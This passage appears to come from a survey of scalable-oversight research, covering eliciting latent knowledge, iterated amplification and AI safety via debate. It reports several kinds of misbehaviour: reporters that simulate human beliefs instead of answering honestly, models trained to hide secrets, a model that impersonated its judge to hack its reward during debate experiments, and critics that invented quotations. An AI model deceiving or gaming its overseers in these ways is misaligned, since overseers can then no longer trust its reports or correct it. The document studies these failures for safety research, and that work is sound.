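By the end of 2021, Christiano, who had previously run OpenAI's language model alignment team, was working at the Alignment Research Center (Filan, 2021). That December, he and two co-authors published a more limited version of the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). They imagined an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor forecasts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system searches for actions whose forecast looks good to people. It might find a way to stop a thief, or it might let the thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera.

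The two videos look the same, but the predictor seems to know the difference, because it had to take the picture into account to forecast what the camera would show. Christiano and his co-authors wanted to add a reporter, a second output of the same network that would answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" The obvious way to train it is on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would do equally well:

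- The **direct translator** finds what the predictor knows about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
- The **human simulator** works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and gives that as its answer.

If the thief leaves a convincing picture, the translator answers no and the simulator answers yes. The people who label the training data can't correct this mistake, because they would make it too. If they mislabel even a few training cases, the simulator will score higher than the translator because it copies their errors.

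Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is a weaker goal than universality. The reporter must honestly answer clear questions that people already understand, but people need not learn everything the predictor knows. Christiano and colleagues thought this might be enough, since people who can tell whether they are safe can leave harder questions to their wiser future selves.

AI helpers trained by amplification or debate could teach people more about the world and so let them label harder cases. Christiano and his co-authors argued that this might not be enough even if the helpers were perfectly honest. Training a network to predict how proteins fold might take much less compute than training one that can also explain the folding. An AI guarding a diamond in a vault could likewise exploit physics that neither the people nor their helpers understood. People might try to adopt the predictor's model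 of the world instead, but that model might have no concept of a diamond. In its announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center named translating between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty.

Developers could also try to make training prefer the translator. One way is to penalise complicated reporters, since the simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But if the predictor represents the world as atoms, translating from atoms to diamonds may be even more complicated. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses another way, which is to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. A dishonest reporter could earn that reward by using the state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that fit the video. *Two challenges for ELK* adds that a model's beliefs are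 hard to tell from its other representations. For example, a predictor that considers a burglary and rules it out represents the burglary without believing in it.

In the 2021 report, Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a solution for every case was possible, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

A theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) now supports part of the original worry. The paper defines an honest answer as the one most probable according to the AI system's own model of the world. The theorem concerns an evaluator who rewards answers that match his best guess. If he makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, any system that performs optimally under all conditions will simulate him instead of answering honestly. If he makes no mistakes in training but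 would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a simulator. For example, even if an engineer labels every program in the training data correctly, the system may have learned to recognise code the engineer would approve rather than correct code.

The theorem rules out a guarantee but does not establish how often training goes wrong. It also applies only to training that does not favor some equally capable systems over others. Friedl and colleagues leave open the possibility of using a model's internals to tell an honest system from a simulator. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes another approach, in which a model is trained under several levels of oversight and then, in use, asked to behave as it would under an ideal evaluator. The model still has to extrapolate, because its training never included an ideal evaluator.

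Experiments have recovered hidden knowledge in simpler cases. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model gave advice suited to a woman but said it had no information about the user's gender. A second AI system, acting as auditor, had to guess the secret. Methods that examined the model's internals helped, but the most effective methods used only its input and output text. A stock-market table with unlabelled rows would be a much harder test, because in these experiments the auditor knew what kind of secret to look for and a person could easily understand every secret.

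Developers have since begun to use natural language autoencoders, models trained to describe another model's internal activity in plain English. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that researchers used them while training Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and found cases where the model appeared to be reasoning about a grader that neither the prompt nor its output mentioned. This is close to what a reporter is supposed to do in ELK, applied to a model that people use.

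Such a reader can also fail much as the human simulator does, by guessing from the nearby text without using the internal activity. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls this objection text inversion. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites evidence that a reader can pass existing tests using only the conversation, and that readers often report their own knowledge instead of the studied model's. But related readers have recovered secrets that appeared nowhere in the conversation, which guessing from the text cannot explain.

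*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) measured how often a reader's descriptions of a language model's internal activity were true. In an ordinary version of Pythia-160M, a small language model, 48% of the words in the descriptions were grounded in the internal activity, but only 6% were true of the text the model was processing. Training the model itself to make its contents easier to read raised the share of true words to 44%. An overseer still could not rely on descriptions in which more than half the words were untrue.

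The gap matters a great deal if the output is a plan for making the next AI system safe. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that optimisation will concentrate an automated researcher's mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them, and that the researcher's solutions may depend on arguments people cannot evaluate.

### From limiting the answer to informing the listener

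The low-bandwidth oracle was meant for a listener who did not know why it had chosen its answer, so its designers kept the answer short and wrote the list of possible answers themselves. Informed oversight allows an answer of any length on any subject, but the listener must know everything the system knows about that answer. A person can still make the final decision, but it will be a good one only if they have that knowledge or a reporter that supplies it honestly.

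The reporter is a kind of oracle, since it only answers questions. Counterfactual scoring would stop it from gaining anything by influencing its readers, but somebody would still have to score the answers that nobody read. When the camera shows a perfect picture of the diamond, the scorer does not know whether the diamond is still there either.

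## Iterated amplification: training a model on the work of a person and its own copies

Nobody can run HCH, the idealised tree of people answering questions, because it needs thousands of exact copies of one person. Iterated amplification trains a single model to approximate the tree. In the amplification step, a person, Hugh, works on a question with several copies of the current model. In the distillation step, the model learns to give the group's answer quickly and by itself. Hugh and the copies together usually do better than one copy, so the model improves. The cycle then repeats with copies of the improved model.

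Suppose each group contains Hugh and two copies of the model, and the first model is useless. After one round, the model does the work of one person. After two rounds it does the work of Hugh with two such helpers, or three people, and after three rounds the work of seven. After n rounds it stands in for

2ⁿ − 1

people, so 20 rounds would give about a million. This assumes that the model loses nothing each time it learns to reproduce the group's work.

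### From ALBA to AlphaGo Zero

Christiano gave the idea a definite form in 2016 with a proposal named ALBA. A human trains the first agent by rewarding it, copies of that agent help the human reward a better one, and so on. To show exactly how the system would work, Christiano also wrote code, *alba*, using stand-ins for AI abilities that did not exist yet. He wrote that it still had "a number of deal-breaking problems". Later descriptions used the name iterated distillation and amplification, or IDA. The index to his essay series *Iterated Amplification* calls the method a general outline that developers can fill in with different algorithms for learning rewards, for amplification and for making the model robust.

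In October 2017, DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that had learned Go by playing against itself. For each position, it predicts which move it will eventually choose and who will win. To choose a move, it uses both predictions to guide a search of 1,600 steps. Training then adjusts the move prediction to match the result of the search. Better predictions make the next search stronger, which gives the predictor a better target.

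Christiano drew the comparison that month in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*. The quick prediction corresponds to the model, the search to amplification, and the training to distillation. He hoped that a well-meaning model would stay aligned when given longer to think. He did not suggest using AlphaGo Zero's search outside Go, because a search for ways to achieve a simple goal in the real world would not stay aligned.

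Go also has an advantage over most questions: every simulated game has a winner under the rules, even if both sides play at random, so bad predictions eventually turn out to be wrong. Hugh's group would have no similar way to find out that its answer about economic policy was wrong. Christiano agreed with a commenter that AlphaGo Zero was better grounded for this reason and more likely to be stable, and said that this had partly motivated his own experiments.

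Yudkowsky made a related point in his 2018 challenge to the method. He imagined a Go-playing network that plays a little better when it runs for longer. Developers could train it to produce the result of a long run immediately, then repeat the process. But if its play stops improving beyond a certain running time, and no outside score corrects it, repeating the training won't take it past that level. Christiano accepted that amplification could do no better than letting a person think for as long as necessary, but didn't consider this a serious limit.

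### The algorithm

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned the idea into a working training method. It involves an expert H, a model X that answers questions, and a second model H′ that learns to imitate the expert. Four processes run at the same time:

1. H answers a question Q with X's help. H asks a subquestion Q₁, X replies with A₁, and so on for k subquestions, until H gives a final answer A. The system stores the whole record, (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A).
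2. H′ learns from these records to predict H's subquestions and final answers.
3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with X's help.
4. X learns to predict those answers from the questions alone.

H′ makes the method practical because it only has to learn how the expert splits questions and combines answers, which should take far fewer examples than learning to solve the whole problem. H′ has to keep training throughout, because the answers it receives from X keep changing.

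One of the test problems shows how X improves. It has 64 numbered seats and a rule that sets where the person in each seat moves next. To find where somebody will be after 13 moves, H asks X where the person will be after six moves, then where someone starting from that seat will be after six more, and finally looks up one more move in the rule. At first X cannot answer questions about six moves, but H can work out two or three moves from the rule alone, so X learns those answers first. H can then use X's answers to work out four to seven moves, then eight to 15, and eventually up to 63.

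Once trained, X answers immediately, without asking subquestions, and may not solve the problem the way H did. Christiano and colleagues considered this flexibility important, because splitting a problem into independent parts is often much less efficient than considering it as a whole. But this flexibility also means that people may be unable to follow the model's reasoning, even if they can follow the decomposition used to train it.

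### Five toy tasks

In the experiments, a hand-written program stood in for the human expert. The table gives the number of times each experiment consulted it.

| Task | What X had to find | Queries to the program |
|---|---|---:|
| Permutation powering | Where an item ends up after repeated rearrangement | 7,000 |
| Expression evaluation | The value of one variable in a chain of definitions | 6,000 |
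| Union find | The label shared by everything connected to a given point | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | The distance between two points in a network of one-way links | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | The sum of a function over all inputs that fit a pattern | 10,000 |

For comparison, the researchers trained models directly on the correct answers, which took tens of millions of examples. X learned almost as quickly without seeing those answers, but each question took about twice as much computation because the system had to generate its own training targets.

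These results show that the loop can be stable and efficient when a reliable way of splitting the problem already exists. They do not show whether people can find such a way for real problems, or whether a model could learn the messy methods people might use. The program always followed a sound procedure, and questions about basic facts (such as a single move between seats) always received correct answers. Christiano and colleagues also chose tasks with known answers so they could check the results, whereas the method is meant for problems whose answers nobody knows.

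The experiments also didn't really test safety. X was a small network with no incentive to mislead anyone, and a simple program can't be persuaded or tired out as a person can. In OpenAI's announcement of the work, Christiano and Amodei called their exploration preliminary and expected later versions to include human feedback.

### Summarising books

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) brought people into a similar process in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. They trained versions of the language model GPT-3 to summarise novels. These models could read only 2,048 tokens (pieces of words) at a time, and the books in the training set averaged over 100,000 words, so they used a fixed rule to cut each book into sections. The model summarised the sections, then groups of those summaries, and continued until it had one summary of the book.

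At each level, people wrote example summaries or chose the better of two summaries the model had written, and the researchers trained the model on both. A person judging a high-level summary read the summaries it was based on instead of the original text. Reading the whole book would have made each piece of training data over 50 times as expensive.

For the final test, the researchers used 40 popular books published in 2020. Two people read each book, wrote a summary, and rated the other person's summary and the models' summaries from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6, and over 15% received a 5. People's summaries sometimes got those scores too, but on average they were significantly better than the model's. The model's summaries often read like lists of events.

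The whole-book scores were also significantly lower than the scores for any single step, because mistakes accumulated from one level of summary to the next. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks a woman for her hand. The chapter makes clear that he wants to dance, but the model was given only a short passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. Someone judging the next level would see only that summary and have no reason to mark the proposal wrong. Even without such errors, the final summary may miss resentment that builds up through details each too minor to include in a chapter summary.

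Training at the higher levels was disappointing. A model trained only on the opening part of each book, with one level of combining summaries, did about as well as one trained on whole books. Wu and colleagues suspected that part of the problem was that each round of training used summaries from an earlier model, while the new model had to work with its own summaries, which were different. Any version of iterated amplification could have this problem, since each improvement in the model changes the answers that the next group receives.

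The study is good evidence that people can supervise work they have not read in full. It is weaker evidence for the complete method, because it used a fixed rule to split the task and left out the final distillation, which would have produced a model that goes straight from book to summary.

### Later training on a model's own work

More recent methods use parts of the same loop. *ALMA* (2024) describes several rounds of training in which a model based on Llama 3, Meta's open language model, generates most of its own data. People supplied 9,000 labelled examples, less than 1% of the usual number. The method improves the judge that scores the model's responses by combining several scores and training the judge further on its own output. The resulting model came within 0.1% of Meta's instruction-trained version on one standard test. Combining scores is a simple form of amplification, but the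 method does not split the question into parts, and averaging cannot remove a mistake that all the scores share.

Anthropic reported a method in 2025 that needs even less human input. An algorithm searches for labels that are consistent with one another, and a reward model trained on them outperformed its human-supervised counterpart on a standard test. The result suggests that a model can sometimes learn more from its own judgements than from human labels, although even perfectly consistent labels can be wrong. It does not test amplification, because no person coordinates the copies.

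### The safety argument as an induction

Christiano wanted to preserve alignment through every round of training, so that nobody would have to add it to a powerful system at the end. His argument has the form of a mathematical induction:

- The first model, A₀, is aligned.
- If Aₙ is aligned, a group consisting of Hugh and several copies of Aₙ is aligned too.
- If that group is aligned, so is Aₙ₊₁, the model trained to reproduce its work.

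If all three premises hold, every later model is aligned, however capable it becomes. At each step, the overseer is a group that includes several copies of the latest model, so it should always be a little more capable than the model in training.

But small doubts about the premises add up. If each amplification and each distillation has an independent 99% chance of preserving alignment, the chance that it survives 50 rounds is only about 37%. Alignment here also means something fairly modest. William Saunders, in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), summarised Christiano's aim as an agent about as capable as one trained by some known but unaligned method. According to Saunders, Christiano did not claim that such an agent would never do anything catastrophic, or that it could safely design a successor, which some people had hoped an oracle would do.

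In *Prize for probable problems* (2018), Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. In his challenge that same year, Yudkowsky raised doubts about all three premises.

### Is there a safe start?

Yudkowsky very much liked the proposal's idea that an exact imitation of a decent person would be as safe as that person and would avoid the usual dangers of a system that searches for high scores. But he thought it was harder to imitate someone exactly than to outperform them. For example, it would be harder to build a program that plays Go exactly like the Japanese master Shusaku than one that beats him. A learner able to imitate a whole human mind would therefore already be extremely powerful, and its developers would have to trust it before the first round of amplification. If they knew how to make that learner safe, they might not need the rest of the method.

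Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible. He planned to start with models less capable than people, which might make many mistakes without pursuing harmful aims. The 2018 system went further and started with a model that answered at random. Starting with a weak model is a good answer to the worry about the first round, but the model must eventually become powerful, and its safety then depends on the earlier rounds.

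Another critic questioned whether "aligned" keeps the same meaning as a system becomes more capable. *ALBA: can you be "aligned" at increased "capacity"?* considers a reward that matches human happiness perfectly in ordinary circumstances and in a few unusual ones that people have thought of. A weak agent may never encounter any others, but a stronger one could create situations that the reward doesn't cover, so an aligned agent may stop being aligned merely by becoming more capable.

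### Does distillation preserve alignment?

Training selects a model for what it does on the training examples, so the model may have aims that nobody intended. Yudkowsky's example is a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. It is easy to check that the cube ends up solved, but much harder to check that the program does nothing else, such as use the computer's memory to send out phone signals. A model that inspectors cannot tell from a human could likewise have any fault they cannot detect.

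The worse possibility is a model that pursues its own aims and imitates the group only while doing so serves those aims. One of Saunders's readers compared this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but it produced people who want many other things and use contraception. The reader thought iterated amplification was real progress in defining a good target for training, but that getting a model to meet that target was a separate problem for almost any machine learning approach.

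Christiano's answer had two parts. The first, informed oversight, would give the group enough insight into the new model's reasoning to recognise a harmful side effect. The second was to look for situations in which the model would behave especially badly, by searching for inputs that make it fail, proving that it can't fail in certain ways, or examining its internal workings. He told Yudkowsky that if either part turned out to be impossible, he would largely give up on the approach. The 2018 experiments tried neither. *AI alignment topics*, a list of problems Christiano was offering to fund work on, includes worst-case guarantees for learning systems as an open question.

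The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is still working on this question years later. Its researchers hope to track the structure that forms in a model during training, use it to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure, and train the model to lower that estimate, without waiting for a failure to occur. So far this is only a plan, and it cannot yet replace a distillation method that developers can trust.

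Safety measures at this step may also slow development too much. One commenter on Christiano's AlphaGo Zero essay gave only a 10% chance that developers could build an aligned system of this kind in at most five times the time needed for an unrestricted one, and a 60% chance that they could do it in at most 100 times. These figures are guesses, but Christiano thought that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly doom an approach, because less careful developers would get ahead.

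### Does amplification preserve alignment?

Yudkowsky objected to HCH mainly because a group of well-meaning people can carry out a harmful procedure without understanding it. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano described how this could happen by accident. A group asks "What does the user want?" and gets back a rough description of the user's values. Someone then asks which action is best according to those values. Both questions sound innocent, but together they create an agent that pursues an approximate goal as hard as it can, which the method is meant to avoid.

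Christiano wanted every member of the group to be *corrigible*, meaning that it is honest, follows instructions and helps people notice and correct mistakes. He suspected that a roughly corrigible system would help its overseers make it more corrigible, just as a rough model of human preferences could improve with use. One sceptic suspected that training would more often produce systems that *seem* corrigible until they are strong enough to stop cooperating. Christiano's argument also doesn't show that a group would be safe from innocent-looking pairs of questions. He admitted that being sensible would not be enough and that Hugh would have to know which kinds of optimisation cause trouble, which researchers did not yet understand.

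Even a trustworthy group may include an occasional unreliable member. If an answer depends on ten decisions and each has a 1% chance of going badly wrong, the answer has nearly a 10% chance of being bad. To reduce this risk, Christiano proposed *reliability amplification*, in which three agents discuss a decision, each suggest an action, and then vote.

If each agent independently turns bad with probability ε, the chance that at least two of the three do so is about

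3ε².

With ε at 1%, a vote fails 0.03% of the time in the best case, where two good agents always outvote a bad one. An answer that depends on ten such votes then fails about 0.3% of the time. This is lower than the original 1%, so repeating the process makes the system both more capable and more reliable. By the same calculation, the starting error rate has to be below about 3%, or errors grow faster than voting removes them.

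The best case depends on the good agents recognising a bad suggestion. If they cannot, and choose among the three suggestions at random, the chance of failure is still 1%. Voting also doesn't help much if the bad agent is far cleverer than the others, because it can influence the discussion. When a task takes several steps, each agent may have a different plan, so if the group adopts one agent's first step and that agent then fails, the other two may not know how to continue.

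### The narrow channel returns

Voting cannot help if the same message misleads every copy of Hugh. Christiano used the word "attack" for a message that makes an agent stop cooperating. He proposed *security amplification*, which shows each copy only questions too simple to contain an attack.

Saunders named two ways of using a human overseer. A *high-bandwidth* overseer has between 15 minutes and a day for a task and may read as much of the material as time allows. A *low-bandwidth* overseer receives only messages from a limited set and passes anything longer to other copies without reading it. Christiano guessed that a set of 100 million (10⁸) possible messages would probably be safe and that a set of 10³⁰ would probably not. The smaller set corresponds to about 27 bits per message, or any two words from a vocabulary of 10,000, and the larger to about 100 bits, or about seven such words.

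Christiano chose 100 million partly because a small team could do the equivalent of testing that many random questions. One person writing a question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, would produce about 200,000 in a year, so ten people would produce 2 million. He thought that looking deliberately for dangerous questions would find them at least 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling.

One way to apply the restriction is meta-execution, in which copies examine a message piece by piece. For example, Hugh might fail whenever he reads the phrase "not playing solitaire". If no copy sees the whole phrase in the input, an attacker would have to get the copies to produce it themselves, which should be harder than sending it.

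The restriction also removes some of the group's abilities. No copy of Hugh could read a whole French sentence, so translations would get worse. If the pieces were small enough, the group might not know French at all and would have to consult a dictionary. Saunders pointed out that people could in principle write down Hugh's response to every permitted message and replace him with the resulting table. Any reason to doubt that a huge number of copies of this table could solve a problem is therefore also a reason to doubt that low-bandwidth overseers could.

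Wei Dai applied the same reasoning to corrigibility in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* Helping someone requires common sense about what people mean and judgement about what they want and need. Much of this is tacit, like a translator's feel for a language. Wei Dai argued that if a model learns to be helpful only from small pieces, its overseer will be much too literal. Christiano answered that the group could learn what it lacked from outside sources, including human experts. It would then have to judge well which sources to trust, using only the abilities that remained after the restriction.

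Saunders became more nervous about iterated amplification once he realised that Christiano probably intended the low-bandwidth version. In that version, somebody first has to work out how to reason in explicit small steps, which the model then learns, whereas people often find the approach plausible because they picture thoughtful humans teaching a machine to reason as they do. The high-bandwidth version seems easier to build and makes better use of human common sense, but one corrupted copy can easily corrupt the others.

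Keeping messages small may not even make the group secure, because copies that can run any computer program together could run one that an attacker has hidden in the input. Christiano later wrote that meta-execution clearly could not work by itself, though he still found the basic approach plausible.

### From asking about a successor to training one

The 2018 model only answers questions, but Christiano also intended the method for systems that act, such as personal assistants. The method does not require confinement and removes any limit on subject matter. The training questions have to include every subquestion that might come up, so developers must cover a broader range than the questions they care about. Only the low-bandwidth version keeps the narrow channel, which protects the people inside the process from the messages they receive, though the final answer can still be as long as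 a book.

Episodes remain partly separate in iterated amplification. Wu and colleagues rewarded each summary individually, so the model earned nothing for making a later summary easier to write. But copies of the model help produce the answers it learns from, so the method loses the protection of counterfactual scoring, as Hubinger's contest entry did.

People's role in decisions also shrinks as training goes on. At the beginning, Hugh reads every answer he uses. Later, H′ takes over most of his part, and by the end the overseer may consist almost entirely of copies of the model. Each model helps to train its successor directly, whereas in the bootstrapping plan people would have studied an oracle's advice before building the successor. People may therefore have to judge iterated amplification before it starts, since they will understand less and less of what later models do.

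## Debate and recursive reward modelling: AI helpers for the judge

Iterated amplification needs a person who knows how to split a hard question into easier ones. Debate leaves that work to the AI system by giving it an opponent. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two copies of a model to argue in front of a human judge. Both copies see a question, and each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and the judge picks the copy that gave more true and useful information. The winner is rewarded at the loser's expense. After training, people can ask for an answer without holding a debate.

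The proposal assumes that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, a debater's best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible, even on questions the judge could not answer alone. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes debate as a way of getting advice safely from highly capable AI systems, which was also the purpose of an oracle.

### Following one branch

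Irving and colleagues gave the example of someone asking where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, says Alaska, and the other, Bob, says Bali. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, she gives up, and the judge only has to check how long the service takes.

Alice had every reason to raise her strongest objection to Bali, so the judge can consider the passport and ignore the beaches, the weather and the air fares. She can't switch her answer from Alaska to Hawaii, since that would concede that Bali beats Alaska. The full case for Bali might involve thousands of points and counterpoints, but a debate between strong opponents follows only one line through them. The debate can still mislead the judge if Alice overlooks a better objection.

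### What a quick judge can decide

To estimate how far debate could extend a judge's abilities, Irving and colleagues turned to complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems take to solve. They replaced the person with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can answer only questions that are quick to solve. If Alice may offer a supporting argument, it can also confirm answers that are slow to find but quick to check. If Bob may then reply, Alice needs an argument that survives every possible reply:

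∃x ∀y H(q, x, y).

Here q is the question, x is Alice's argument, y is Bob's reply and H is the judge's verdict. The formula means that there is some x for which the judge sides with Alice whatever y Bob chooses. Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for all" to the formula. If the number of statements can also grow polynomially, perfect debaters can lead a suitable judge to the right answer for any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

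Counting prime numbers shows how a simple judge can settle a very large question. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,499 primes below a million, one more than the true number. Bob makes her split the total into primes below 500,000 and the rest. The true counts are 41,538 and 36,960, so she has to exaggerate at least one of them. Bob picks a half she has exaggerated, and she splits that count too. After at most 20 rounds they reach a single number that Alice counts as prime and Bob does not. The judge only has to check that each split adds up and then test whether that one number is prime.

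The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues offered it only as an analogy. The analogy suggests that debate could establish much more than the judge could work out alone. Whether real people are good enough judges is an empirical question.

Debate is closely related to HCH, the idealised tree of people who answer questions by consulting copies of themselves. PSPACE can describe either a long contest between two players or a deep tree of questions. Beth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI, used a travel question to explain to Filan how debate differs from amplification. Amplification delegates subtasks, while in debate two models each propose a destination and criticise the other's. The five-level tree described earlier had 11,111 people, each answering a question. A debate through the same tree would visit only five of those questions, one per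 level, but Bob would have to be able to tell at each level which of Alice's answers was wrong.

The comparison with HCH is not exact. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* grouped debate, basic HCH and recursive reward modelling as able to reach PSPACE. A follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, proved that basic HCH can reach EXP, the problems a computer can solve in exponential time. Researchers believe EXP is larger than PSPACE, but nobody has proved it.

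### The handwritten-digit experiment

Irving and colleagues tested the game on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Both debaters could see the whole image, but the judge, a small neural network, could see only the pixels they revealed. One debater argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They took turns revealing one pixel at a time until the judge had seen four or six, and neither could lie about a pixel's value.

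| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest wins if the liar can change its claim | Honest wins if the liar commits to a digit |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

In the last column, a result counts as a win only if the honest debater beat all nine possible lies about an image. Committing to a digit in advance made a great difference, because a liar who can adapt has many more chances to find a combination of pixels that misleads the judge. Most of the remaining successful lies were that the digit was an 8 or a 9.

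The experiment supports the idea that an opponent can help a judge who sees very little. But the debaters found their moves by searching directly for whatever would sway the judge, so the researchers did not have to train them. A pixel is also much easier to verify than a claim about economics or AI safety.

### Flaws that nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported trials in which people debated physics problems before human judges. They chose judges who passed a critical reasoning test but got at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the problems would be too hard for them.

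Dishonest debaters soon found ways to exploit the rules. Some used an ambiguous phrase early on and chose its meaning later, once they knew which one would help. Barnes and Christiano responded with cross-examination, in which a saved copy of a debater explains what it meant without knowing how the debate continued. Human debaters can't be copied, so a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate took that role. Debaters could also gain by overstating their confidence. If a claim is 98% likely to be true, a debater who calls it 99.99% certain will look better than an honest one 98% of the time. The researchers therefore proposed scoring stated probabilities with a proper scoring rule, like the one in the counterfactual oracle design.

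They found no remedy for what they called *obfuscated arguments*. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim F. She chooses another claim, A, that has a 50% chance of being true as far as anyone in the debate can tell, and argues:

- A is true.
- If A is true, F is true.

Either A or the statement linking it to F must be false. Bob knows that Alice has made an error, but he has only a 50% chance of challenging the false statement. Alice can defend each statement in the same way, by splitting it in two. After ten rounds, her argument consists of 1,024 statements, exactly one of them false, and Bob has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching it. The judge checks whichever statement Bob reaches and almost always finds it true.

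Distrusting long arguments would not help, because an honest expert may also need one. A dishonest critic could then say that the expert's argument must contain a mistake somewhere, and the judge would see much the same debate as when an honest critic attacks a dishonest argument. In some honest arguments from the physics trials, the two sides disagreed at the last step only about whether a statement was 96% or nearly 100% likely to be true. An expert's reasoning may be short but rely on concepts and experience that take far longer to explain in terms a layperson can check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* makes the same point about AI systems, whose short calculations may expand into human-checkable versions too long for the AI to write out.

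Barnes and Christiano concluded that the hope of reaching PSPACE was too optimistic. If debaters have limited computing power, people can essentially trust only arguments that a debater could write out and have checked in full. The problems such arguments can settle form a class called MA. Amplification has a similar weakness, because someone may split a question into parts that the model cannot answer.

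### Scoring the uncertainty

Bob struggles in the example because he has to pick one statement as false when he knows only that one of them must be. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) lets him state his uncertainty instead. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each is true. Alice then chooses one to discuss further and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. She gets a higher reward if she correctly identifies a large error.

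With the 1,024-statement argument, Bob can give F a low probability and still say that each final statement is about 99.9% likely to be true. Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, so she can't find a large error in his figures and gains almost nothing from the argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob can do this on average with computation comparable to Alice's, if each claim splits into only a few parts.

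The protocol also has to let Alice win when she is right, which requires a *stable* argument. Suppose each of her supporting claims has at most a probability ε of being wrong. Her argument is stable, with parameter ρ, if

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρε.

If a drug is judged effective when most published studies support it, and two thirds of them do, ρ is 4. A 5% chance of error in each study then gives at most a 20% chance that the majority changes. For a chain of 1,024 true steps that must all be right, ρ is 1,024, so even a 0.1% chance of error in each step could overturn the conclusion.

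Bob can therefore defeat a correct but fragile argument by doubting many of its steps a little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, and say their protocol mitigates the obfuscated arguments problem. But the protocol does not give the judge a way to recognise a long honest argument in which every step matters. That is a serious limitation for alignment research, where a single overlooked loophole can ruin the case for a training plan. The July 2026 version of the paper also corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint.

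Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, found a simpler protocol for the same kinds of problem. Bob can either win by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, or choose one of her claims to challenge. In their example, Alice says that two thirds of the papers in a field support her, when no majority does. At least a quarter of the papers she counts must then be wrong, so Bob has at least a 25% chance of catching her by picking one at random. If she had claimed 50 papers out of 99, only one might be wrong, and he might have to check all 50 to find it.

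A full check of three levels of argument, with 99 papers or similar claims at each split, would cover about 970,000 claims. Bob has at least a 1 in 64 (4³) chance of reaching a false one in a single debate, so 300 debates would give him about a 99% chance of catching Alice. Li and colleagues proved that their guarantee holds for every question, while the prover-estimator guarantee holds only on average. They also proved that no protocol that uses human judgement only by asking for verdicts can do substantially better on these problems. Further progress would require knowing something about how people reach those verdicts.

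### Debate in practice

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that developers need a training process that teaches a model to find correct answers, as well as a judge that can certify them. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested such a process at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a version of the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with a smaller model as the judge. The judge saw only the proposed solution in the ordinary setup, but in the debate setup it also saw a criticism written by a copy of the trained model.

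Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers included text impersonating the judge or the critic, and its accuracy later fell even as its reward rose. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic and at 74.7% with debate, and with debate it stayed close to that peak. Training on the correct answers raised accuracy to 77.3%. The stability matters more than the two-point gain, because developers who don't know the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

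The critics were not especially honest, though. They also attacked correct solutions, often over trivial ambiguities in the question. When the researchers weakened the judge, critics invented quotations and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the solver reply partly made up for the judge's weakness. In early experiments with no length limit, critics won almost every debate by writing at length, so the researchers capped criticisms at between 50 and 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think that models trained on debate will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

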